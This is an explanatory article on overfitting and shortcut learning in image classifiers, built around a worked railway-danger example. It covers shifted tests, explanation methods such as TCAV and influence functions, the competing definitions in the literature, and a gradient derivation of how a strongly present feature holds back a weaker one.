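# Overfitting and shortcut learning in vision systems, and whether people can detect them from explanations

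## Image classifiers, their tests and their explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "cow", "pneumonia" or "dangerous". Developers use an algorithm to fit the labelling rule to a large set of examples instead of writing it themselves, and the resulting rule may depend on parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the task. Some researchers call this overfitting when the classifier uses irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones, and shortcut learning when it uses them instead. A classifier with either fault can score well on tests for a long time. One way to try to catch the fault is to have people review explanations of the classifier's decisions, but whether this works depends largely on the reviewers.

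Take a system that sorts photographs of people near railway tracks into dangerous and not dangerous. It should pick out the person a step away from the rails and pass over the one walking off across a field, and on the photographs its developers have kept for testing it is nearly always right. Now suppose that all the dangerous photographs come from the same location. The psychologists Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, use this example to show how a system could learn the place and not the danger. Its score would look the same either way. (The case is hypothetical: their own experiment used a simulated system, and nobody has reported this fault in a working one.)

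Danger is also hard to learn from pictures. Müller (2025) points out in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* that children playing football beside the tracks and a lorry stuck on a level crossing look nothing alike, and that both are dangerous because of what is happening and where. Even expert train drivers disagree about which scenes are dangerous and why, so the labels are hard to keep consistent. A model trained on them might infer danger from the presence of a person alone.

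### Training and features

Training starts from pairs, each consisting of an image $x_i$ and the label $y_i$ that someone has given it. The model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for an image lies from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over all $n$ pairs as small as it can:

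$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

This formula doesn't represent why a label is correct. If the colour of the gravel lowers the loss as much as the position of the person does, the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

A feature is a property of the image on which the model's output can depend, such as a colour, a texture, the outline of an animal, or the distance between a person and the rails. A feature is relevant if it bears on the task as people intend it, and irrelevant otherwise, even if it predicts the label well in the data. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of the subject, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand, which has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. Relevance can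 also depend on the setting. Train drivers infer risk from the surroundings of a track, but Müller and Klausing could treat the background as irrelevant because all their pictures came from one railway testing facility, where it varied only superficially.

### Two kinds of test

A model can reach a low loss by fitting quirks of the images it was trained on, so its score on those images is poor evidence of how it will do on others. Developers therefore hold some images back for testing, commonly by splitting one collection at random into a training set and a test set (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). Since both sets come from the same source, a good test result means that the rule the model learned works on more images of the same kind. This is a same-source test (the technical term is "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed).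 A shifted test, or out-of-distribution test, uses images that differ systematically from the training images.

Geirhos and colleagues show the difference with a toy problem. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using images in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No same-source test can distinguish between these rules. The training data alone did not determine which rule the network would learn. The design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole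 image, would have prevented it from learning the location rule.

Camera traps are fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from 20 of these cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on ten of the locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those ten and on images from nine new locations. With empty frames removed, the classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The species were the same and their overall mix was similar, so a change of animals probably does not explain the gap.

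When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at old locations and 19.56% at new ones. This halved the gap, from about 22 percentage points to about 11, which is consistent with the background causing part of it. But the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at old ones, and a new camera also brings different lighting and a different viewpoint, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the background.

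Such gaps persist in larger models. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports results for CLIP, an existing model trained on a huge number of captioned images, after further training on camera-trap pictures from Africa. It labelled 84.77% of images correctly on the African dataset and 16.17% on an American one. The species also differ between the two datasets, so this shift is much harsher than the one between neighbouring cameras, and the drop does not measure reliance on background alone.

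A correlation in the dataset lets a model pass the first kind of test and fail the second. Two properties are correlated when they occur together in the images more often than chance would produce. Many such correlations are natural. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a grass detector works passably as a cow detector, but it fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Other correlations come from the way people collected the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Collecting more images of the same sort does not remove a correlation like this.

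Suppose a collection of railway images has equal numbers of dangerous and harmless scenes, and one particular level crossing appears in 95% of the dangerous scenes and 5% of the harmless ones. A rule that labels a scene dangerous if it shows that crossing, and harmless otherwise, is right 95% of the time on the training images and about as often on a test set from the same source. On a shifted test set where the crossing appears equally often in both groups, the rule is right half the time, no better than chance.

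To design a shifted test, somebody has to know what to shift. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, so she will not think to remove the tags from her test images. She can still ask for explanations of the model's decisions and look for something odd.

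### Three kinds of explanation

Here, an evaluator is a person who judges a model by reviewing its decisions and explanations. Most of the explanations that evaluators see come from methods applied to an already trained model. Depending on the method, an explanation connects the decision to a region of the image, a concept that people can recognise, or particular images from the training set.

An attribution map, or saliency map, is a heatmap of how much each part of an image is estimated to influence the model's output for one label. In the simplest version, a pixel's score is the gradient, which measures how much that output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Another version, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has received a share of it. The evaluator is meant to infer that the bright areas mattered.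 The map is reassuring if those areas cover the person and the rails, but not if they cover a signal box in the distance.

Such a map shows a location, and the evaluator has to guess what the model picked up there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* with a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map is brightest over the black eye and the red stripe on the head, but it does not show whether colour or shape was decisive. Müller (2024) lists the same limitation in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies. On the railway, a bright patch around someone's feet could mean that the model uses the gravel or the distance to the rails.

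Concept-based explanations try to supply the missing "what", and they come in two forms that put quite different demands on the evaluator. One is a score for a concept that the evaluator names in advance. The best-known method is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", an analyst gathers pictures of striped things, a set of random pictures, and pictures of zebras. The method then goes through these steps:

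1. It runs the striped and the random pictures through the model and records the activations (the internal values) at one layer.
2. It fits a simple linear classifier that separates the two groups, and takes the direction $v$ that points from "random" towards "striped".
3. For each zebra picture $x$, it computes whether the model's output for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. This sensitivity is $S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$, where $f(x)$ stands for the activations and $h$ for the function that turns them into the output for "zebra".
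4. It reports the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

A score of 0.9 means that a push towards "striped" would raise the zebra output in nine zebra pictures out of ten. The score counts only the sign of each change, not its size. Any set of pictures will produce some direction, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. If they do, the evaluator should infer that the model's output for the whole class is sensitive to the concept. A railway evaluator could test "this level crossing" in the same way, but only if she thought of the crossing first.

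The other form needs no guess beforehand. The evaluator sees concept images, taken from a dataset, that activate the model much as the classified image does. Achtibat and colleagues select theirs by first finding which internal units contributed most to a decision, and then searching for the images in which the same unit contributed most. For one unit in a network that had labelled a picture "dog", the search found a dozen image segments that a person would sum up as "fur". The evaluator does this summing up herself, by comparing the concept images with the classified one and sorting their features into those that all of them share with it (retained features) and those that only some share (varied features). The model presumably uses the retained features. If five concept images show people at different distances from the tracks, all in front of the same bridge, she should suspect that the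 model is using the bridge to classify the image.

Influential training examples trace a decision back to the data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a counterfactual: how would this prediction change if one particular image had been missing from the training set? Retraining the model once for every missing image would take far too long, so they estimate the answer. For a training image $z$ and a test image $z_{\text{test}}$, the effect on the test loss of giving $z$ slightly more weight in training is approximately

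$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a single image. The two gradients describe how the loss on each image changes with the parameters. The matrix $H$, the curvature of the average training loss, reflects how strongly the rest of the training set limits the change in parameters that one image can cause. The method ranks the training images by their scores. Sign conventions vary; in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, a positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

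The evaluator looks at the top-ranked images and asks what they have in common with the test image. Koh and Liang show why this can be informative even when the decision is correct. They trained two quite different models to tell dogs from fish and chose a picture of a fish that both classified correctly. The two training images most helpful to one model, a neural network, shared the distinctive markings of a clownfish, while those most helpful to the other matched the test picture only superficially. The neural network also drew on some pictures of dogs that looked nothing like the fish, so the ranking is not always easy to interpret.

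### Four links at which a flaw can be missed

An evaluator will reject the railway system for judging by location only if the model does judge by location, the explanation shows this, the evaluator notices it, and the evaluator considers it a flaw. If any of the last three conditions fails, the evaluator approves a flawed model, and the approval doesn't show which condition failed.

The data alone can't show whether the model has the flaw, because a model trained on data in which location correlates with danger may or may not learn to use location. Whether an explanation shows the flaw depends on the explanation method as well as the model. A concept score for "person close to the tracks" doesn't measure the influence of the bridge, and an attribution map that highlights half the scene doesn't single the bridge out.

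A flaw is easy to see when an explanation isolates it, as with a cropped patch that contains only a watermark. It is harder to see when the concept images are whole scenes, because the evaluator has to notice what repeats across several pictures while also keeping track of where each person is standing and what they are doing. An exact repeat of the same bridge is about the simplest case. Müller and Klausing point out that in practice the images might have only countryside or sunny weather in common, with no scene repeated.

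An evaluator who notices the bridge also has to treat it as evidence of a fault in the model. She might instead take five matching backgrounds as a sign that the model has represented the scene precisely, and rate it higher.

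## Irrelevant features used in addition to relevant ones, or instead of them

A vision model can use irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones, which Müller and Klausing call overfitting, or instead of them, which they call shortcut learning. For example, a railway classifier that relies on the bridge in the background may also rely on where the person is standing, or it may ignore the person altogether. Müller and Klausing attribute overfitting to training that went on too long and made the model's representations too precise, and shortcut learning to a biased dataset. In either case, the model may fail when the surroundings change.

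The faults differ in practice because a model that uses both the bridge and the person's position will still react, at least sometimes, when somebody steps onto the track, while one that uses only the bridge never will. But textbooks usually define overfitting without mentioning features, and some researchers would call both faults shortcuts, so the same word can mean different things in different papers.

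### Overfitting as a gap between two errors

The standard definition compares a model's error on its training images with its error on new images from the same source. *Generalization*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the distribution behind it. In symbols, the two errors are

$$R_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \hat{\theta}), \qquad R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(x, y; \hat{\theta})\right]$$

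where $P$ is the source of the images and $R$ is the average loss on an endless supply of new ones. Nobody can compute $R$ exactly, so developers estimate it from the images they held back. If $R$ is much larger than $R_{\text{train}}$, the model has overfitted.

The textbook illustrates overfitting with a student who prepares for an exam by memorising the answers to previous years' papers. She scores 100% if the questions come up again but may do badly if they don't. Another student has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% in both cases. The definition concerns only the difference between a student's scores on repeated and new questions. The best deep-learning models often do far better on their training data than on new data, but this gap is not necessarily bad, because performance on new data is what matters in the end.

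Müller and Klausing cite a review for their account of overfitting, but *An Overview of Overfitting and its Solutions* (Ying, 2019) also describes it as a failure to fit both the training data and unseen test data, with noise and small training sets among the causes. Using irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones is therefore different from overfitting in the standard sense, and neither implies the other. A model that uses the bridge as well as the person's position can do equally well on the training and held-back photographs, because the bridge is just as good a clue in both. A model that has fitted mistakes in the labels can do worse on the held-back photographs than in training, for reasons unrelated to the background.

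Some authors use the word more broadly. The section *Overfitting* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* includes regularities found in the training examples but not in the test examples "or in the world from which the data is taken". If a bridge appears with danger in one photo collection but not along the rest of the line, a model that relies on it could count as overfitted in this sense. This is closer to Müller and Klausing's usage, although it doesn't require the model to use any relevant features as well.

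### Sorting rules by the tests they pass

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests on which they succeed. Their scheme starts with all possible rules and narrows the set in steps:

1. Most rules fail even on the training images. In the task of telling stars from moons, "call it a star if there is a white pixel" is useless because the moons contain white pixels too.
2. Some rules succeed on the training images but fail on new images from the same source. These use what Geirhos and colleagues call overfitting features, which is the standard sense of the word.
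3. Some rules succeed on both but fail on a shifted test. These are shortcuts, such as telling stars from moons by their location.
4. The intended rule succeeds on all of these tests. For stars and moons, it is the one that uses shape.

In this scheme, a rule is a shortcut if it fails on a particular kind of test, regardless of which features it uses. A rule that combined shape with location would still be a shortcut if its accuracy fell sharply when the layout changed.

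The scheme also covers a case that Müller and Klausing's definitions leave out. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of elephants, so it is hard to call it irrelevant. The networks err by relying on one relevant feature, texture, and largely ignoring another, shape.

### Five rules for the same railway

Extending the earlier level-crossing example to five rules that a model might have learned makes the disagreements easier to see. Half of all scenes are dangerous, meaning that a person is near the tracks. The crossing, now called location A, again appears in 95% of the dangerous scenes and 5% of the safe ones. Suppose the model can read both the location and the person's distance from the tracks from a photograph without error. The same-source test keeps the same percentages. In the second test, A appears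 in half of the dangerous scenes and half of the safe ones. In the third, it appears in 5% of the dangerous scenes and 95% of the safe ones.

| Rule | Same-source test | Location independent of danger | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous only if near and at A | 97.5% | 75% | 52.5% |
| Location only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Weighted sum of distance and location | 100% | 100% | 100% |
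| Memorised photographs, random answer for new ones | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The near-and-at-A rule classifies all safe scenes correctly, because nobody in them is near the tracks. It classifies dangerous scenes correctly only if they are at A, as 95%, 50% or 5% of them are, depending on the test. Averaging each of these percentages with the 100% for safe scenes gives the figures in the table.

The model computes the weighted sum $s = 2d + l$ and answers "dangerous" if $s$ is positive. Distance $d$ is +1 for a person near the tracks and −1 otherwise, and location $l$ is +1 at A and −1 elsewhere. The possible scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Changing the location changes the score by 2 but never changes its sign, so the model makes no errors.

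The same-source test makes the memorising rule easy to spot, since the rule's accuracy falls from 100% on the training photographs to 50%. The test hardly separates the other four rules. On 200 test photographs, they would each make between zero and ten mistakes, so few that a developer could blame them on bad light or a doubtful label. None of the four overfits in the standard sense, because each is as accurate on new photographs from the same source as on the training photographs. Yet the near-and-at-A rule overfits in Müller and Klausing's sense, because it uses location in addition to distance. Geirhos and colleagues would call it a shortcut, because it passes the same-source test but does badly on the shifted tests.

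The weighted sum is harder to classify. It makes the same decisions as the distance-only rule, so no accuracy test can distinguish the two, but its score depends on location. Müller and Klausing write about the features a model includes in its representations, so they would presumably say it uses location in addition to distance, whereas anyone who defines use by the model's decisions would not.

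A model can also overfit in the standard sense and follow a shortcut at the same time. Delzer and Bender note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) that the few training images that contradict a correlation may not stop a model from relying on it, because the model can memorise them. Suppose the railway model goes by location and memorises the 5% of training photographs for which location gives the wrong answer. It then scores 100% in training and 95% on the same-source test. The five-point gap comes from the memorised exceptions. On the shifted tests, the model scores 50% and 5%, the same as the location-only rule.

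### How much harm use in addition can do

Accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a rule makes, and that would matter a good deal to a railway choosing between two rules. The rule "near or at A" has the same three accuracies as "near and at A" (97.5%, 75% and 52.5%). But the "and" rule misses everyone on the tracks anywhere except A, while the "or" rule raises a false alarm for everyone at A who is a safe distance from the tracks.

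The weighted sum looked harmless only because distance had just two values. If $d$ can instead take any value from −1 to 1 with equal probability, and a scene is dangerous when $d$ is above zero, location outweighs distance whenever $d$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This happens in half of the scenes, and in those scenes the rule errs if location points to the wrong answer. Provided that location depends only on whether a scene is dangerous, and not on how near the person is, accuracy is 97.5% on the same-source test, 75% when location is independent of danger, and 52.5% when the correlation is reversed, the same as for the near-and-at-A rule. The weighted sum still gives the right answer when the person is clearly on the track or clearly far away, but it can fail in borderline cases.

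The weights matter as well. Suppose distance again has two values, but its weight is 1 and location's is 2. Distance still changes the score, so in a sense the model uses both features, but it always makes the same decision as the location-only rule. The effect of using an irrelevant feature "in addition" to relevant ones can therefore range from slightly changing the model's confidence to determining every decision, regardless of the person.

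Researchers disagree about whether a model that uses irrelevant features in addition to relevant ones has learned a shortcut. Delzer and Bender complain that the field has split into communities that study much the same failure under different names and mostly cite only their own work. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the terms, agrees with Müller and Klausing that a model takes a shortcut if it relies on spurious features *instead of* relevant ones.

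Other definitions are wider. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that predict how well different algorithms will perform on a given problem, divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part has to satisfy two conditions:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}$$

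The spurious part carries information about the label $y$ that the core part doesn't, but only in the training data. Any reliance on the spurious part then counts as shortcut learning, even if the model also uses the core part.

Strictly applied, this definition excludes the railway example. Distance fully determines the label there, so location adds no information even in training, and the rule that uses only location wouldn't count as shortcut learning. The example is excluded only because we assume that the model reads distance perfectly. In real photographs distance is hard to judge, so location could add information about the label.

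Two other papers treat the difference as one of degree. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) measures how far a model over-relies on an easily extracted feature at the expense of a more predictive one, which allows for any mixture of the two. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) divides shortcut learning into two processes, promotion of the spurious feature and degradation of the core feature. It separates them by comparing networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and late layers mostly by losing the core one. A network that undergoes only promotion uses the irrelevant feature in addition to the relevant one. The more the core feature degrades, the closer the network comes to using the irrelevant feature instead. This suggests that the two faults can be points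 on a single scale, however they arise in training.

### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct way to find out what a model uses is to change only one feature of an image and see whether the output changes. In the railway example, the rules give the following outputs for the four kinds of scene.

| Rule | Near, at A | Near, elsewhere | Far, at A | Far, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | dangerous | dangerous | safe | safe |
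| Near and at A | dangerous | safe | safe | safe |
| Near or at A | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous | safe |
| Location only | dangerous | safe | dangerous | safe |
| Weighted sum (score) | dangerous (3) | dangerous (1) | safe (−1) | safe (−3) |

A tester can check for reliance on location by changing the background while keeping the person in the same position. The location-only rule changes its answer every time. The near-and-at-A rule changes its answer only if the person is near the tracks, and the near-or-at-A rule only if the person is far from them. Swapping the backgrounds of only safe scenes would therefore miss the first of these two rules, and swapping those of only dangerous scenes would miss the second. The tester needs both kinds of scene, and also needs to move the person. The weighted sum gives the same decisions as the distance-only rule in all four scenes, so the difference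 shows only in the scores.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an everyday example. Nearly all photographs of keyboards also show a monitor, which may be easier for a model to detect. The score for "keyboard" drops if someone removes the monitor from the picture, but stays quite high if they remove the keyboard and leave the monitor. Removing only the monitor would show that the model uses it, but not how little the keyboard contributes.

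It is difficult to change only one thing in a real photograph. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of pictures from nine broad classes, such as dogs, vehicles and insects, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. Because pasting leaves traces that might themselves confuse a model, they compared two pasted versions, one with a background from the same class as the object and one with a background from a random class. Both versions contain the traces, so the difference in accuracy should come from what the background suggests about the class. This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on the nine classes.

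The ImageNet models lost between 11 and 21 points when objects were moved to another background of the *same* class. Without this control, a comparison between original pictures and pictures with random backgrounds would have counted that loss as an effect of the background's class.

Xiao and colleagues also analyzed the pictures individually. For about 35% of them, the models they had trained gave the right answer on the original picture but a wrong one when the object was on a random background. In some of these cases the background alone was enough for the right answer, and in others the model needed both object and background. The same model can therefore use the background instead of the object for one picture and in addition to it for another, so the distinction applies to single decisions as well as to whole models. The 35% figure probably overstates how often the models needed the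 original background. The count had no same-class control, so it includes pictures on which the model failed because of the pasting or because the new background misled it.

Current models still use an object's surroundings in addition to the object itself. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including recent designs trained on both images and text. When they showed the models objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs. When they removed the object and filled the hole, six representative models still named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, although they had about a thousand labels to choose from. So the models rely mostly on the object, but its surroundings also help them identify it.

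Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects into scenes that were less and less typical for them. Accuracy fell gradually, by roughly 9 to 19 points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst. This fits a weighted sum of object and background features better than a rule that either uses the background or doesn't. But on a minority of backgrounds, more often human-made settings than natural ones, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

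They also looked inside one of the models, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and combines the evidence from them. For some pictures, many patches pointed to the right object, but the final answer was still wrong. Finding relevant information in a model therefore doesn't prove that the model used it.

### When is the extra feature harmful?

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) proposes calling a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class when the object is missing from the picture. For example, a classifier that had learned to associate bird feeders with hummingbirds labelled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird". *Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images with controlled backgrounds, uses the same criterion and tests for harm by reversing the correlation between background and label.

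The railway rules show a weakness in the criterion. A tester who applies it would look at scenes at A with nobody near the tracks. The location-only rule and the near-or-at-A rule label these scenes "dangerous" and fail. The near-and-at-A rule labels them "safe" and passes, even though it requires location A and so misses every person on the tracks anywhere else. In a system meant to detect danger, missing people is arguably a worse fault than raising false alarms. The reversed test does reveal this fault, since accuracy drops to 52.5%, so the criterion and the test that *Spawrious* pairs with it can give different results.

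### Who decides what is irrelevant

All of this assumes that location is irrelevant, which the photographs alone don't establish. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution to the stars and moons example is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people usually have clear expectations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with pictures of land birds and water birds. The water behind the birds is a spurious clue if the task is to classify them by their own characteristics, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is relevant and the plumage is spurious.

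Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means that the correlation isn't causal, but only 12 of the 287 papers they reviewed relied on that meaning. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation wouldn't generalise to other data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a human wouldn't use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. All four can apply to the same correlation, as when a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's metal token. In other cases only some apply. For example, a model might pick up a sign of disease that no doctor uses but that works in every hospital.

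Bell and Wang particularly criticize the habit of treating backgrounds as irrelevant by default. One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, which shows a person posing with their catch. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the dataset allows one label per picture and has no label for "angler". Someone who wanted to know what was happening in the picture would need to consider the person too.

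There is a good case for letting models use context. People, including train drivers, use it all the time, and they react faster to objects that appear where they expect them. A clue can also be useful without being a cause. Bell and Wang point out that the height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated only because both follow the moon, but one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness. Removing context can also reduce accuracy. A model that Xiao and colleagues trained on objects with random backgrounds did 17.3 points better than the ordinary model on pictures of that kind, but worse on ordinary photographs.

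People are usually said to depend on context less than neural networks do. Geirhos and colleagues note that human judgements suffer much less than those of neural networks when the context is missing. For example, a train driver who relies on the surroundings can still see a person on the track in an unfamiliar place.

Context is good evidence only if the correlation holds where people will use the system. The reason for the correlation gives some indication of whether it will. If the dangerous photographs come from A because the photographers happened to stage them there, there is no reason to expect the correlation to hold outside the collection. If A is a crossing where people take more risks, it might. But even a real correlation has exceptions. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) explains that neighbouring buildings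 usually share the same condition, so looking at the neighbours helps on average but misleads when one building differs from the rest. A model that uses the neighbours can therefore have higher average accuracy even if the building that differs is the one rescuers most need to find.

"Where people will use the system" also needs a definition. Bell and Wang object that researchers require correlations to generalise but rarely say to what. No correlation holds in every conceivable set of images, so requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious. A correlation might hold in another city but not on another continent. Somebody has to choose where it must hold, and Bell and Wang mention a proposal that parties with different interests, such as developers and intended users, should define the tests.

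The near-and-at-A rule makes no mistakes if the railway installs the camera at A and never moves it, because every scene is then at A and the rule depends only on distance. At any other place, the rule would label every scene safe.

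## How training produces overfitting and shortcuts

A network trained on the railway photographs could learn any of several rules, because more than one makes the training loss very small. The rule it learns depends on which features it picks up first and which photographs it still gets wrong afterwards. Memorisation and shortcuts both result from how the loss turns errors into parameter changes.

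### The images that still change the network

Training moves the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This is gradient descent. With two labels, developers usually use the logistic loss, the two-label case of what is called cross-entropy. Write $y = +1$ for "dangerous" and $y = -1$ for "safe", and let $s$ be the model's score, which is positive when the model answers "dangerous". The loss on one image is

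$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-ys}\right)$$

In a very simple model, the score is a weighted sum of two features, $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The gradient for each weight is then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = -\, y\, x_j \, \frac{1}{1 + e^{ys}}$$

The fraction at the end, the remaining error, is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 when both labels are equally probable under the model and 0.01 when the right label has a probability of 0.99. An image that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore hardly changes the weights, whatever features it contains. Deep networks compute the score in a more complicated way, but the same fraction multiplies the gradient of every parameter.

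### How a network comes to memorise

Suppose a network has learned to judge distance and gives 99% probability to the answer that distance implies. Of its 1,000 training photographs, 50 are mislabelled. Its error is 0.01 on each of the 950 correctly labelled photographs, or 9.5 in total, and 0.99 on each of the 50 mislabelled ones, or 49.5 in total. The mislabelled photographs are only 5% of the training set, but they now account for about five-sixths of the total error. No general property sets them apart, so the network can reduce the error on them only by fitting something particular to each one, such as a cloud or a scratch on the lens.

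Most networks have more than enough parameters to do this. ResNet-18, a standard and fairly small image classifier, has about 11 million. Small collections make it even easier, because chance details are more likely to coincide with the labels. If a detail appears at random in half of all photographs, the chance that it appears in all of eight dangerous scenes and none of eight safe ones is 1 in 65,536. If a network can compute 100,000 such details, one or two should match the labels perfectly. With 800 photographs, almost certainly none would.

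Long training matters because the odd photographs dominate only late in training. At the start, every photograph has a remaining error of about 0.5, so the correctly labelled majority outweighs the rest. Developers therefore often stop early, checking accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the version that did best. They also use regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss. The most common form, weight decay, adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, so memorising an image has to lower the original loss by more than the larger parameters raise the penalty.

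These precautions work because the details of one training photograph don't recur in the held-out images. Testing on held-out images doesn't reveal that a network relies on the level crossing, because the crossing appears in those images too.

Delzer and Bender measured how large the resulting error can be. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on nine small training sets, eight of which had 800 images each. In four of those eight, an irrelevant feature matched the label in 98% of the images, which left eight exceptions for each label. In the other four, the feature was uninformative for one label and almost always absent for the other, with eight exceptions in all. The ninth set, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a natural correlation. The researchers increased the regularisation during training and kept the version that scored best on held-out images.

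To see failures on the exceptions, researchers divide the test images into groups by label and irrelevant feature. The railway has four groups: dangerous at A, dangerous elsewhere, safe at A and safe elsewhere. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of them:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{images in group } g}$$

The location-only rule is right 95% of the time overall, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The near-and-at-A rule also has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it misses everyone on the tracks anywhere but A. The average of the four group accuracies is useful alongside the worst-group figure because it distinguishes the two rules, at 50% for location-only and 75% for near-and-at-A.

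In seven of the nine sets, Delzer and Bender's networks classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. On new images, the same seven networks had worst-group accuracies between 1.0% and 42.1%. They had memorised the exceptions without learning what the exceptions had in common. One network's task was to recognise breast cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. It scored 99.0% on held-out images with the same mix of hospitals and labels, and 55.3% on a test with equal groups. In another set, the task was to judge the brightness of a small red square, and the background's brightness was irrelevant. The average group accuracy was 51.1% and the worst was 1.8%, almost exactly what a rule that used only the background would score.

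### How one feature holds back another

Now suppose the two-feature model trains on a collection with no wrong labels, in which location matches danger perfectly. Let $x_2$ be distance, which is +1 when a person is near the tracks and −1 otherwise. Let $x_1$ be location, which is +3 at A and −3 elsewhere. Location has larger values to represent its stronger signal, since the background fills most of the photograph and the person only a small part.

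Both weights start at zero. Every photograph has the same remaining error, and each step raises $w_1$ three times as much as $w_2$. Location's contribution to the score is therefore always nine times that of distance. As the score grows, the remaining error shrinks, and so do the gradients for both weights. The table compares the weight on distance with what it would have been if the photographs had contained no clue to location. One unit of training time is 100 steps at a step size of 0.01.

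| Training time | Weight on distance, location present | Weight on distance, location absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

After ten units, the model with both features assigns 99% probability to every correct label, almost entirely because of location. Relying more on distance would still lower the loss, but the loss is already close to zero.

When the two features conflict, as with a person near the tracks at another place, the score is $-9w_2 + w_2 = -8w_2$, and the model answers "safe". It follows location in every such case, even though it has learned something about distance. Replacing the background with plain grey would make $x_1 = 0$, so distance alone would determine the answer and the model would always be right.

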